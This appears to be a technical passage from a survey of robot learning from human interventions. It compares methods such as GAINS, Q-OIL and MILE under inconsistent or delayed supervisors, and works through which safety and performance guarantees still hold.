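Zhang and colleagues keep the task reward and estimate the whole range of outcomes for each action instead of only the average. GAINS draws several candidate actions and takes the one with the best average over its worse outcomes. Suppose a quick grasp returns 10 with probability 0.9 and $-1$ otherwise, while a slow grasp always returns 8. The quick grasp has the better average, 8.9, but it averages only 7.8 over the worse half of its outcomes, so the learner chooses the slow one.

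On a simulated box-arranging task, GAINS succeeded 94% of the time and RLIF 50%, although Zhang and colleagues also gave RLIF the reward for success. On two real tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, GAINS reached a success rate of over 90% within an hour.

It isn't clear how much of this comes from handling inconsistent supervisors. In the box task, success fell by 13 points without the cautious choice of actions, and by 31 without a change to the loss function that helps the learner use rare successes. In the simulator, people decided when to intervene, but a trained program supplied the corrections. For the box task, Zhang and colleagues had trained that program with GAINS. The method also can't distinguish a dangerous action from one to which the supervisor reacts unpredictably, so it tends to avoid both.

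Q-OIL works without having to identify which earlier action was to blame, because it adds a bonus to the steps under human control, which the robot can record exactly even if the takeover came late. A separate value estimate without the bonus keeps the bonus from spreading to the steps before the takeover, where it would reward the robot's mistakes. With real supervisors, Q-OIL performed best of the six methods, while RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps available. The bonus loses influence as takeovers become rare, but Q-OIL also copies the corrections with a fixed weight, so poor corrections can still affect the final policy.

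Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the supervisor's anticipation. A person can't see the robot's next action in advance, so they compare their own action with what they *expect* the robot to do. In simplified form, the probability of an intervention is

$$\Phi\Big(\frac{\Delta-c}{\sigma}\Big)$$

where $\Delta$ is how much better the supervisor's action seems, $c$ is a threshold, $\sigma$ measures inconsistency and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. MILE trains a model of the supervisor's expectations together with the robot's policy.

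In this model, some inconsistency can make the gate more informative. With $c=1$ and $\sigma=0.5$, the supervisor intervenes 2% of the time if the expected action is as good as their own, and 16% of the time if it is worse by 0.5. With enough data, the learner can detect this difference. A perfectly consistent supervisor with the same threshold would not intervene in either case. Teegavarapu and colleagues' finding that people respond to stalled progress suggests that a model based on the next action is incomplete, but their comparison didn't include MILE's gate.

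None of these methods comes with a theorem about how well the learner performs under a supervisor whose delays vary.

### Which guarantees survive

The bounds on unsafe actions hold for supervisors with memory and changing standards. The bounds add up the risk of each step, so they only require this risk to stay below $\varepsilon+\kappa$ whatever has happened before. TS2C's floor also holds, because the performance difference lemma still applies when the executed action depends on the past. If a late supervisor lets flagged actions through on a share $\lambda$ of discounted time, and each can lose up to $u$, the floor drops by $\lambda u/(1-\gamma)$. With $\lambda=0.01$, $u=2$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the drop is 2 out of 100.

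DAgger's no-regret argument holds however the labels change, even if an adversary chooses them. But inconsistent labels increase $\varepsilon_N$, the error of the best single policy. For example, if the supervisor labels a state "steer" in half of the rounds and "coast" in the other half, no deterministic policy can match more than half of those labels. Reaction time doesn't matter if the supervisor labels recordings afterwards.

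RIFT proves that the learner triggers no more interventions than its prior. The proof compares total interventions, so it also covers delayed gates. But it holds only if training finds the policy with the best total, and the van example shows how ordinary value learning can fail to find it.

The guarantees for learning from warnings depend most on the supervisor. More data can compensate for random errors, moving the penalty can correct for a fixed delay, and a larger state can account for a short memory. Biased errors and delays that vary in an unknown way have no known fix unless the learner gets other information, such as a task reward or the supervisor's own account of the delay. Learners that ask for help have a similar weakness, because a mentor who changes their mind about a state can make old answers wrong, and the theorems don't cover answers that arrive too late.

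SAILR's bound for driving alone also fails in its full form, because it relies on a gate that always leaves the learner an acceptable action. But the step of its proof that compares drives with and without the guard holds for any supervisor, however late or inconsistent:

$$\Pr(\text{crash alone})\ \le\ \Pr(\text{crash or takeover under supervision})$$

This lets us test a finished learner without modelling the supervisor. If the learner completes 300 supervised drives with no crash or takeover, we can be 95% confident that it would crash on at most about 1% of similar drives without supervision. False alarms make the test harder to pass but don't weaken this guarantee, and if the supervisor misses a danger and the learner crashes, the crash still counts as a failure.
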